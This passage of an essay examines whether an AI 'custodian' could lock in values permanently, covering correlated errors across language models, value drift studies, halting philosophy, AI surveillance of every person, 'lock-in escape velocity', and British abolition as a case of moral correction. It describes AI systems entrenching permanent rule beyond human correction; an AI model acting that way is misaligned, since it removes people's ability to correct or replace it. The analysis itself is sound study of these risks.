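Majority voting can't correct errors that all the copies share. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and they all err on the same questions, the majority is also wrong 1% of the time, however many copies vote. Even a small chance of shared error makes voting much less reliable. Suppose each copy's 1% error rate combines a 0.1% chance of a flaw that affects every copy at once and a 0.9% chance of an independent error. Three copies then reach a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as if all their errors were independent,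 and adding copies can't bring the rate below 0.1%.

Today's language models share many errors, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and the more accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Copies of a single mind would presumably have even more errors in common.

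Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting among copies only to correct random drift, and it should work for that. But voting would not correct a grave error in the original values, because every copy would share it. For example, copies of an ancient Greek mind that accepted slavery would all vote for slavery.

A shared flaw could also change what a custodian does while its stated values stay the same. In the *AGI and Lock-In* discussion, Wei Dai imagines a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure matters and there should be as much of it as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but a weakness in reasoning shared by all the systems leads them to accept it, and they start producing something other than pleasure. Finnveden broadly agrees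 that this remains an open problem for any civilisation that goes on thinking about its values, though he expects many reviewers and repeated trials would help.

### Halting philosophy

An institution that feared drift enough could stop thinking about its values. If some argument kept persuading well-informed copies to reject the original values, the institution could settle the question with a safe compromise, then build simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it from the other copies. Finnveden and colleagues add that it could refuse to explore any philosophical idea it did not need and, with enough power, prevent everyone else from doing so. Values that would not survive scrutiny might then last indefinitely because nobody examined them. In the most extreme version, the institution would also halt technological and social change, so that no question arose that its founders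 had not already considered.

This would sacrifice a great deal. An institution that stopped technological progress too early might never leave Earth, which the ageing Sun will make uninhabitable in a billion years or so. In the *AGI and Lock-In* discussion, Finnveden describes a milder version, in which a few AI systems work on technology and none does anything resembling ethics. Finnveden says this seems a bad idea. Dai doubts that philosophy could stop while technology went on, because people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely. Dai also thinks that how much value would be lost matters more than feasibility, for example if the only way to fix values throws away 99% of what the future could have been worth.

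But the case for premise 2 is strongest at this extreme. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years because it could do so by stagnating completely. They also concede that institutions with serious philosophical ambitions might all end up behaving similarly, for instance if some form of moral realism is true. In that case, only an institution that refused to pursue certain inquiries could keep different values. So if inquiry tends to lead to moral truth, a custodian with badly mistaken values would have to avoid inquiry to keep them.

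A benevolent custodian would not want to ban philosophy, since well-informed people today value free thought, and it might not have to. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution could usually let its subjects discuss what they liked, because no idea could threaten its rule if its AI supporters stayed loyal. The custodian would only have to keep moral philosophy away from the copies of itself that make the decisions. It would need to censor its subjects only if exposure to certain ideas could make its own systems disloyal and free discussion made those ideas too common for the systems to avoid.

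### Why earlier regimes fell

Regimes that sought permanence have kept falling, which seems to count heavily against premise 2. Finnveden and colleagues reply that these regimes fell for particular reasons, each of which might stop applying.

Foreign powers have ended or changed many regimes, but an AI custodian that governed the whole world would face no outside pressure. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire stood for about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because they saw richer and happier societies abroad. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns, but it took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

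Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors often want something different. Caplan thinks this was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The effect may be smaller than he thinks, since an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if he had not aged. An AI does not age, and an assassin cannot kill one that has copies in many places. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had trained an AI to imitate him closely and then staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Generational turnover, which may also drive moral change, would then no longer affect who held power.

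New technology has changed what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. If people eventually discovered every important technology, inventions would stop changing values. Even before that, a custodian far ahead of everyone else would lose power only if some invention gave its opponents an enormous advantage.

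Rebellions often succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside, which loyal AI systems would not do. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that a custodian could afford to have one AI watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting as much computing power as they think a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, and they expect the price to fall a lot. They doubt that a custodian would need this much surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space that it did not control. Natural disasters are a smaller threat, because asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger civilisation mostly by blocking out the Sun, and machines can run on nuclear power.

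These arguments weaken the evidence from history but do not eliminate it. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that their list of causes is complete, and a new kind of ruler could fail for a new reason. Most of their replies also assume that a single power already dominates the world, which is true in the custody scenario but may not be true in the real future.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler would not need all these tools at the start. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes leaders who can count on staying in power for ten years. They use that time to make a further twenty years very likely, then use the twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He says such leaders have reached "lock-in escape velocity", because they can extend their hold on power faster than it runs out.

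Staying in power for a very long time is easier than it sounds if each step doubles the time covered. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing the seventeen steps needed to cover more than a million years is 0.95^17, or about 42%. If the leaders also improve with practice, so that the chance of failure halves at every step, they have about a 90% chance of never losing power.

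Value lock-in could become irreversible long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule, and without anyone intending it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI might speed up history so much that people in power would need unusually stable institutions just to be safe for the rest of their own lives. Once they had built these institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort. A custodian appointed for twenty years to see humanity through a dangerous period could become permanent in this way.

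### Feasible and likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lasting stability is feasible, but say much less about whether it is likely. They call their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure that engineers can give an AI the intended values and keep them from shifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability. Although they cannot rule out every source of drift, they think an institution could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

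Engineers would first have to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution seeking lock-in would face an easier version, because human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban competing systems and take as long as it needed to study its own.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that even if an AI custodian could hold values fixed, almost nobody may choose to build an institution whose goals they could never change. Their main reply is that a society has many chances to enter a stable state and may have none to leave it. If the chance of entering one were only 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance would reach 63% over a thousand years and 99% over five thousand. MacAskill expects lock-in to matter sooner. In his Forethought essay, he estimates that the variance in how good the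 future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement, not derived from a model.

Studies of present AI systems give mixed evidence about whether values drift. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six language models repeatedly rewrite the standing instructions that guide their behaviour. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept reappearing in the instructions, even in one run of more than a hundred revisions, but the study did not measure how the models behaved. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with contrasting values, and the differences in their performance shrank about threefold once they could rewrite those values. This suggests that the starting values lost some of their influence.

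*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports the most relevant result for reset copies. Recent AI agents in a stock-trading simulation kept to their goal of making a profit even under pressure to abandon it. But when researchers gave them the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. A fresh copy of a custodian's original mind would also have to learn about the world, and the records of a corrupted predecessor might corrupt it as well.

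The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports formal results on how idealised agents can preserve their goals while modifying themselves. It leaves open whether systems based on language models could do so over many revisions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse powerful AI, predicts that steering AI behaviour through many generations of systems would be even harder than steering one generation. None of this evidence comes from an institution with the supervision and resets that Finnveden and colleagues describe. The evidence still suggests that drift is a real problem for a custodian, though a determined one could perhaps solve it.

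### Rot, competition and culture

The economist Robin Hanson, replying to MacAskill on Overcoming Bias, denies that immortality makes values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, yet it changes and decays. Hanson adds that immortality doesn't bring power, since a world could contain many competing immortals. He finds only one route to permanent rule in MacAskill's book, which is for a single AI to improve itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. He doubts that this will happen, and he argues that even such an AI would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years.

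In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how large programs decay. Programmers keep altering them to suit new needs, and each alteration ties together parts that used to be separate. Further changes become more and more expensive, until the owners scrap the program and write a new one. He sees something similar in legal codes, old firms and empires, and asks whether a world government would decay in the same way.

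Most of his examples are institutions whose members die, disagree and train their own successors, and none could consult an exact copy of its founder's mind. Rot also makes a system rigid before destroying it, so a decaying custodian might find it even harder to change its values. Programs and firms usually disappear when something better replaces them, but a custodian without rivals could decay for a very long time. The argument about custody hardly depends on the aliens, because even a thousand years of slavery would be a catastrophe.

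Hanson generally doubts that values will lock in, but he thinks they will converge much faster if people give central authorities the power to limit competition. An AI custodian would be that kind of authority, so his general doubts offer little reassurance about custody.

Competition is the hardest problem for premise 2. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky treats lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history. He thinks technology could remove many old sources of change, such as ageing, disorder and natural shocks, but would not obviously stop societies from attacking one another. Competition might even put societies that hold their values fixed at a disadvantage, because a power that checked every new AI system for loyalty would advance more slowly than a rival that did not.

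Karnofsky gives several reasons why competition might still end. Whoever first automated scientific research could gain a lead of several centuries' progress. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Space settlements may also be much easier to defend than to attack.

If competition continued, no custodian could keep its values in force forever, but people's values would not necessarily improve. Karnofsky thinks military competition could fill most of the galaxy with beings that do little except strive for resources. They would hold their values because those values help them win wars, and a moral discovery that made them less aggressive would put them at risk. He also describes a future that stays free and unpredictable, but suggests people might have to deliberately protect it.

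Culture might change an AI's values even without war. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson sees no reason why digital minds should drift at a very different rate from people if they inherit our mix of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural rebels. Minds modelled on people and living in their own society might well drift as we do. But the makers of a custodian could try to leave out the admiration for rebels and test every copy for it. If this worked, culture would keep changing among the people in the custodian's care without changing the custodian's values.

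## How past moral discoveries were made

People under an AI custodian might keep changing their moral views even if the custodian never changed its own. According to premise 3, people whose values stay open tend to find and correct their grave errors. The main evidence is the wrongs that people have already corrected. Britain's abolition of slavery is among the best documented, and its causes suggest how much of the process would still work under custody.

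### Britain against slavery

In the late eighteenth century, Britain dominated both the Atlantic slave trade and the sugar industry that depended on it. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* puts the British share at 52% of the slaves shipped between 1791 and 1805 and 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, with both shares rising.

Before the 1780s, most Britons already thought slavery immoral, but almost nobody campaigned against it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, compares this to eating meat today, which he thinks people know is cruel but do anyway. If he is right, Britain's main fault was failing to act on its values, and an AI custodian that held those values might have freed the slaves long before Parliament did.

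But British values were also at fault. People who disliked slavery in general still found reasons why particular groups should be slaves. Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that earlier critics, such as the sixteenth-century Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas, had challenged only particular kinds of enslavement. The demand to end slavery everywhere was new. Even then, nearly all white abolitionists believed in some form of racial inferiority, so a custodian with their values would have freed the slaves without treating them as equals.

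The Quakers, a small Protestant group with no fixed creed, acted first against slavery. Some of them came to think that owning slaves was un-Quaker and persuaded the rest to give it up. The mass campaign in England began with a Quaker pamphlet in 1783, and campaigners founded a national committee in London in 1787. Its supporters boycotted slave-grown sugar and sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788 and another 519 in 1791–92. The second set carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the number of adult men in the country.

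In 1792 the House of Commons voted to abolish the British slave trade, but the Lords shelved the proposal. War with revolutionary France then made conservatives afraid of any reform, and abolition bills kept failing for more than a decade. By 1806 the danger of revolution had receded, and a coalition that favoured abolition had taken office. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

Enslaved people, meanwhile, had always resisted by running away, rebelling and founding free settlements in the backcountry, although colonial owners punished them by cutting off ears and arms. In 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue, then the richest slave colony in the Americas, began the revolution that created Haiti. The Open University identifies these revolutionaries as the truly radical opponents of slavery, and associates the more celebrated British movement with ideas of free trade and free labour.

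British abolitionists had expected slavery to decline once the slave trade stopped. When it did not, they began a second campaign in 1823. In 1831 slaves in Jamaica revolted, and militias led by planters killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. This disgusted much of the British public. A year later, electoral reform gave the vote to many more Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England who formed the core of the movement. Kaufmann and Pape say Dissenters then made up about 21% of the electorate and often held the balance between the parties.

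In 1833 abolitionists delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. Parliament passed emancipation that year, but it gave slave owners £20 million in compensation and required the slaves to work for several more years as "apprentices". It took another round of petitions to end apprenticeship in 1838.

Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the effort cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, most of them from disease. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid in the late twentieth century, gave about 1% of its national product. Most of the British cost was trade that Britain gave up, including the profits of slaving itself, and only a small part was spending on ships and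 diplomats. British West Indian sugar production fell by almost a quarter in the thirty-five years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

Such sacrifices are hard to explain by self-interest. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols off West Africa and found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape agree that the motive was moral, but they do not think it was mainly concern for Africans. Many Dissenters feared that God would punish England for its sins. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as a single corrupt body that oppressed Dissenters at home and slaves abroad. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that people will almost never sacrifice so much for a cause that benefits only foreigners.

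### Whether abolition was likely

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily not have happened. He relies heavily on Brown's research. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), a response to the book, the historian Wyman-McCarthy says that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

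Brown argues that the contingent part was the start of the abolition movement. During the American Revolution, Britons and Americans blamed one another for slavery, which turned an uncomfortable fact into a political issue. After Britain lost the war, people with different aims found abolition useful. Evangelicals, for example, hoped it would help make piety fashionable. Brown thinks that once a movement existed, some law against slavery became far more likely, but that nobody in 1750 had good reason to expect one to form.

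MacAskill's focus on the movement leaves out much of what the slaves did. In a passage that Crooked Timber quotes, he says he is looking for events that are hard to explain, and cites Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious". This is a fair way to look for contingency, but it could mislead anyone who wants to know what ended slavery, because a predictable cause can still be indispensable.

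One argument that abolition was contingent is that slavery existed in most civilisations for thousands of years, and a lasting campaign to ban it began only once. The long wait is good evidence that such campaigns don't start easily. The fact that it happened only once is weaker evidence, because Britain soon pressed the rest of the world to follow it. Nobody can know whether an independent movement would have appeared elsewhere in 1850 or 1900.

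Brown has made this point with varying confidence. He told 80,000 Hours that, given the world of the eighteenth century, the changes of the nineteenth were "very unlikely". In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he denies that today's global consensus against slavery was inevitable but says he is not calling it unlikely.

The main rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. Economic historians have since found that the slave economy was still profitable, and most specialists reject the simplest form of Williams's theory. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable.

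A newer version of the economic explanation is more convincing. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) collected about 12,000 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833, compared 9,134 English parishes, and found that those that industrialised sent more petitions. To separate the effect of industry from other local differences, they used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow.

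Figueroa and Fouka also studied individuals. Manufacturers were the largest group to sign a surviving Manchester petition of 1806, and they tended to sign early. In Parliament, industrialists were more likely than other members to vote against the slave owners' interests in 1833. Only one industrialist had a link to a plantation, compared with 30% of the members with merchant interests. But financial interest does not fully explain support for abolition, since titled nobles gave it less support even though only 7% of them had links to slave ownership. The industrialists also used more language about harm and fairness in their speeches, even on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who had little to lose from abolition and whose values already favoured it.

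This explains who supported abolition better than it explains why the movement began. The petitions began in 1788, after the campaign had started, and the Quakers who started it had religious reasons. Brown rejects the idea that wealth and education reliably improve values, because ancient Rome was rich and held vast numbers of slaves. But he says anyone defending an economic explanation should look at the middle classes, who had enough money to take part in politics but not enough to own slaves. Figueroa and Fouka found their strongest evidence among roughly this group.

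The dispute complicates premise 3. MacAskill uses contingency to warn that good values are fragile. But if abolition depended on luck, open societies do not reliably correct their errors, and *q*, the chance that people with open values would correct a grave one, is lower than the abolition story suggests. If industrialisation made abolition likely, *q* was higher in nineteenth-century Britain but may not stay high when the economy changes. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about liberal values in general. These values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, which would give little reason to expect further improvement once human labour has no economic value.

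Even a small chance of moral correction can become large over time. Suppose an open society has a 5% chance per century of starting a successful movement against some grave wrong. Over two thousand years, the chance that it starts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. It is generous to assume that the chance stays constant, and victories can be temporary. France abolished slavery during its Revolution and restored it in 1802. But under a custodian with frozen values, no number of attempts would change the values that govern society.

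### Protest, argument and security

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson believes that people in power seldom discover their own injustices by thinking. In the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately because they were being wronged, but he thought most slaves should wait decades for their freedom, partly to protect the economy and their owners' fortunes. His principles were the same in both cases, and Anderson attributes his different conclusions to bias.

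Anderson's remedy is what she calls contention, in which people who reject the rules others impose on them complain, demand changes and disrupt ordinary life until others have to respond. This puts pressure on the powerful and also gives them evidence. For example, slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south asking to become slaves. This refuted Southern slaveholders, who wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than free workers in the North.

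Anderson also thinks that people learn morality from "experiments in living", in which they live under new rules and find out whether everyone affected can accept them. After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) argues that freed people helped settle what freedom meant by contesting the terms of their work. A former owner might have thought that paying wages was enough, but the workers could object to other conditions that still resembled slavery.

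This account fits slavery well but overstates how central the slaves' testimony was to the British campaign. Brown says the white abolitionists did not really ask enslaved people what they wanted. Contention also doesn't always lead to improvement, since social movements can be reactionary and can fail, as the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* notes. Anderson's answer in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023) is to judge a change by how it came about. Anderson proposes that a change is more likely to be an improvement if it resulted from learning, for instance by correcting bias.

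The philosopher Peter Singer gives argument a larger role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and to do so they have to appeal to something more general than "this benefits me". Once they accept that their own interests count no more than their neighbours', they can ask why outsiders' interests should count for less. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may end up somewhere they never intended to go.

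The history of British abolition supports part of this account. Kaufmann and Pape say that most Britons had come to think slavery was wrong because they believed in a universal right to liberty, but that this belief did not make them act. Reasoning had extended the moral circle in principle a generation before anyone organised a petition against slavery. So free argument may be necessary for moral discovery, but turning the conclusion into law also took religious fear, political rivalry and organisation.

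Another explanation concerns the conditions in which people are willing to include outsiders. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution gave people a flexible capacity for both inclusion and exclusion, rather than making them permanently tribal, and that their surroundings affect which they develop. *Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress* explains that the signs of danger that encourage exclusion include attacks by other groups, exploitation, competition for resources and infectious disease. According to *Naturalizing Moral Regression*, exclusive moralities can also return when enough people wrongly believe that such dangers exist.

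If Buchanan and Powell are right, a benevolent custodian might greatly benefit moral thought. It would remove the main reasons to fear strangers by ending war and poverty, and it could correct false rumours about threats. People in its care might become concerned about animals or digital minds far sooner than people who had to compete for a living. British history gives this some support, since fear of revolution and invasion stalled abolition in the 1790s and the cause recovered when the danger receded.

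But hardship helped abolition at another stage. An economic depression from 1829 to 1831 led people of almost every class to support parliamentary reform, and the reformed Parliament freed the slaves. Comfortable people may sympathise more readily with outsiders but have less reason to challenge the system that makes them comfortable. This makes it hard to predict whether custody would make moral campaigns more or less common.

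### Whether change needs new generations

The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mostly because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. MacAskill wonders in his Forethought essay on path-dependence whether the same is true of morality. If so, a custodian that never dies would lack one of the main sources of moral change, and so would a population that had stopped ageing.

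American attitudes to homosexuality changed too fast for new generations to account for the whole change. Figueroa and Fouka cite research showing that the share of Americans who approved of sexual relations between adults of the same sex rose from 20% to 60% between 1990 and 2020. Roughly half the adults of 2020 had been children in 1990 or not yet born. If approval among the older half had stayed at 20%, everyone in the younger half would have had to approve for the average to reach 60%. The older half probably began somewhat above 20%, because younger adults were already more tolerant in 1990, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

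Sociologists compare surveys from different years to separate the effect of people changing their minds from the effect of new generations replacing older ones. They estimate how much answers change over time among people born in the same years, and how much answers differ by year of birth at any one time. Suppose that support for a reform rises by one percentage point a year among people born in the same years, and that each later year of birth adds half a point. Over twenty years, people changing their minds would add 20 points. If the average birth year also moved forward by twenty years, new generations would add 10 points, a third of the total.

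The early abolition campaign also grew too fast to depend on new generations. Petition signatures increased about sixfold between 1788 and 1792, and mostly the same adults were alive in both years. Signing a petition doesn't prove that someone changed their mind, especially if they already disliked slavery. But the increase suggests that people can begin to act on a moral view before a new generation replaces the old one. New generations may matter more for moral questions that no campaign has publicized.

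### What custody would leave in place

A benevolent custodian would value free speech and want the people in its care to be safe, so it would preserve several of the past causes of moral change. But most of these causes could change only those people's moral views, not the custodian's.

| Cause | What it did in the past | Under benevolent custody with frozen values |
|---|---|---|
| Protest with leverage | Cost British politicians public support and, after 1832, seats | People can protest, but the leverage is gone |
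| Rival societies | Gave slaves somewhere to flee, and let Britain coerce other slave-trading states | Gone if the custodian governs everyone, though communities could differ within its rules |
| New generations | Brought in people with different attitudes | Continue among people unless they stop dying or fix their children's values, but do not replace the custodian |
| Free argument | Persuaded many people that slavery was wrong | Survives and may flourish, but cannot change the custodian's values |
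| Material security | Probably made people readier to include outsiders | Survives and probably improves |

Protest would lose the most force under an AI custodian. British conservatives gave way on the slave trade in 1807 partly because they needed to look responsive to a public that mostly couldn't vote. After 1832 Dissenters could also vote members of Parliament out. An AI custodian would not need the public's votes, taxes or labour, and it would have no reason to fear a revolution. It could learn what people wanted from a petition with a billion signatures, but the signatories could not withhold anything it needed.

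A defender of custody can reply that the British needed leverage only because their rulers were selfish. Even after the reform of 1832, only about one adult man in seven could vote. A custodian that cared about everyone would act on a reasonable complaint when it first heard it, without forty years of petitions. This reply is strong for wrongs that come from greed or neglect, but weaker for wrongs that come from the custodian's own values. If those values treated digital minds as property, the custodian would see freeing them as theft from their owners.

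People could also change their own conduct without changing the custodian's values. If the custodian permitted the ownership of digital minds but did not require it, a moral campaign might persuade almost every owner to free theirs, which could prevent most of the harm. But the custodian would still protect the remaining owners, and other people could become owners at any time. The British boycott of slave-grown sugar had a similar limit, because it could not force planters to free anyone.

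The loss of rival societies would remove another remedy. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the remaining Atlantic slave trade, much of it by coercing governments that did not want to stop. No outside power could coerce a custodian that governed the world. The custodian could let communities run experiments in living, and one of them might show that humans and free digital minds can live well together. But the custodian would judge the results by its own fixed values, and people elsewhere could not use the experiment to overrule it.

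### Those who cannot campaign

The old causes of moral change may also fail in an open society. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty came from the victims, who argued, protested, went on strike and built movements. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which looks like a moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to. But chickens cannot organise or strike. People who will never exist cannot complain either, although on some views failing to create happy lives is a serious loss.

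Digital minds may be an even harder case, because their makers could design them never to object to serving, and even to enjoy it. The evidence that Anderson finds so powerful in the case of slavery would then be missing. No digital servant would run away, and if asked whether it wanted its freedom, it would say no. Honest investigators could take that answer as proof that nothing was wrong.

British abolition is one of the best precedents for campaigning on behalf of others. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studies ways of helping animals, compares today's animal advocates with the abolitionists because both ask people to act for victims they have little or no personal connection to. The comparison is imperfect because enslaved people could testify and rebel, and the Jamaican revolt of 1831 helped to discredit the planters. The Dissenters who campaigned against slavery also had their own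 disputes with its defenders. Animals and contented digital minds would need human allies who did nearly all the work and gained little from it.

This weakens premise 3 in the cases that matter most to the argument about custody. Animals and digital minds are among the most likely victims of errors in present values, and past methods of correction serve them worst. Under open values, their advocates could at least win elections, change laws and use one society's power to influence another.

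## Whether moral change is progress or drift

Open societies have often changed their moral views, sometimes making great sacrifices to do so. Premise 3 also requires that these changes tend to be improvements. If moral views change without tending to improve, a custodian that froze them would not be preventing moral discovery, and an open society would correct a grave error only by luck.

### Why history seems to lead to us

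Most people today think that moral views have improved over the past few centuries, for example on slavery, democracy and the status of women. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that this impression is weak evidence of progress, because the people judging the past got their values from that same history. If history had gone differently, people would probably approve of the values it produced instead. In a footnote, Forethought compares this to an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand at different points along a beach at sunset. Each sees a line of glints on the water running straight to them, and could think they were lucky to be standing where it ends.

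Even if moral values changed at random, the people who ended up with them would see the changes as progress. Suppose a society's view on some question moves one unit in a random direction each generation. The typical distance between today's view and the view of *k* generations ago is then √*k* units. The view held a hundred generations ago would be about ten units away, the view twenty-five generations ago about five, and the view four generations ago about two. Anyone who assumes today's view is correct will see earlier views approaching the truth, even though each change was random.

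So the impression of progress should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose someone gives even odds to progress and to mere change. She thinks people would see an upward path 95% of the time if there had been progress, and 90% of the time if there had not. Seeing one should raise her confidence in progress only from 50% to about 51%.

Past changes may still have been improvements, but anyone who calls them discoveries needs evidence that random change would be unlikely to produce. In a long random walk, nearly half the steps lead away from where it ends, so centuries of change in one direction on many questions would need an explanation other than chance.

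### The case that people are finding moral truths

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) claims to have this kind of evidence. He is a moral realist who thinks the true morality is broadly liberal, meaning it treats all persons as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He argues that humanity has been moving towards these values for thousands of years, and faster in the last two centuries.

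Huemer cites estimates that between 10% and 30% of deaths in small-scale societies were killings. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval governments executed people for gossip or stealing cabbages, and tortured suspected witches until they named others. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half are now, and slavery is illegal everywhere.

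Huemer accepts that violence may have fallen for many reasons, but he thinks attitudes changed as well. Rulers once earned the title "the Great" by conquering their neighbours. In 1804 the sitting US vice-president killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over insults, which would be unthinkable now.

He doubts that this trend is random, because the changes all fit one moral outlook, have moved in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. He is also not satisfied with explaining each change separately. Slavery may have ended because it suited farms better than factories, for example, but then it would be a coincidence that votes for women, democracy and the rejection of torture spread in the same period.

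Huemer's own explanation starts with people who are, by instinct and upbringing, slightly less biased than their neighbours, and so notice a moral error that others miss. They rarely see the whole truth, because it is too far from what everyone around them believes. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, for example, argued that the state should tolerate other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted toleration for all believers, reformers could ask why atheists should be an exception. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to hold influential positions.

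Huemer says slavery ended because it was unjust. He means that human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so people were likely to realise sooner or later that slavery was seriously unjust, and people tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust. He does not mean that injustice itself is a force that acts on lawmakers.

If Huemer is right, open societies have a good chance of correcting grave errors, even when the victims are animals or digital minds that cannot campaign, because correction depends on reformers' judgement rather than victims' power. His account also supports premise 1, since, as the blog post *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) points out, people who are still improving morally are probably still doing wrongs they cannot yet recognise. For example, a custodian that froze Locke's values would have denied toleration to atheists for as long as it ruled.

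British abolition fits Huemer's account only in part. The reformers did advance in steps, ending the slave trade before slavery, and most of them never accepted racial equality. But Dissenters formed the core of the movement, and the nobles, who were far more influential, supported it less.

### Other explanations of the liberal trend

Forethought describes three other explanations for why liberal values spread, none of which gives a reason to expect further progress. The first is luck. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. The second is that liberal values suit industrial and post-industrial economies, and may not outlast them. The third is pressure to conform, since countries that trade with one another and want to avoid war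 have good reason to adopt similar values.

Pressure can change what people sincerely believe as well as what they do. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy on religious grounds. The US government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of polygamy, but their disapproval is poor evidence that they discovered a moral truth.

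This weakens Huemer's argument from the number of countries that gave up slavery. He charts the dates for 49 of them and asks whether so many separate abolitions could be a coincidence. But British pressure brought about many of them, so they were not separate. When one power pushes others into a reform, the reform's spread may reflect only one moral discovery. Huemer can still ask why Britain turned against slavery, but a change in one country is much easier to attribute to luck.

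Huemer also says that it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Forethought suggests a reason for this. Anyone who points to a case of moral regress has to defend a view that is now unpopular or even taboo, so such cases get little attention. Forethought offers several candidates, all of which it regards as disputable:

- There were no factory farms in 1900, but by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year.
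- Governments imprison far more people than they used to, which causes enormous suffering.
- Families have become much smaller. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people. Someone who thinks that every additional happy life makes the world better may regard this as an immense loss.

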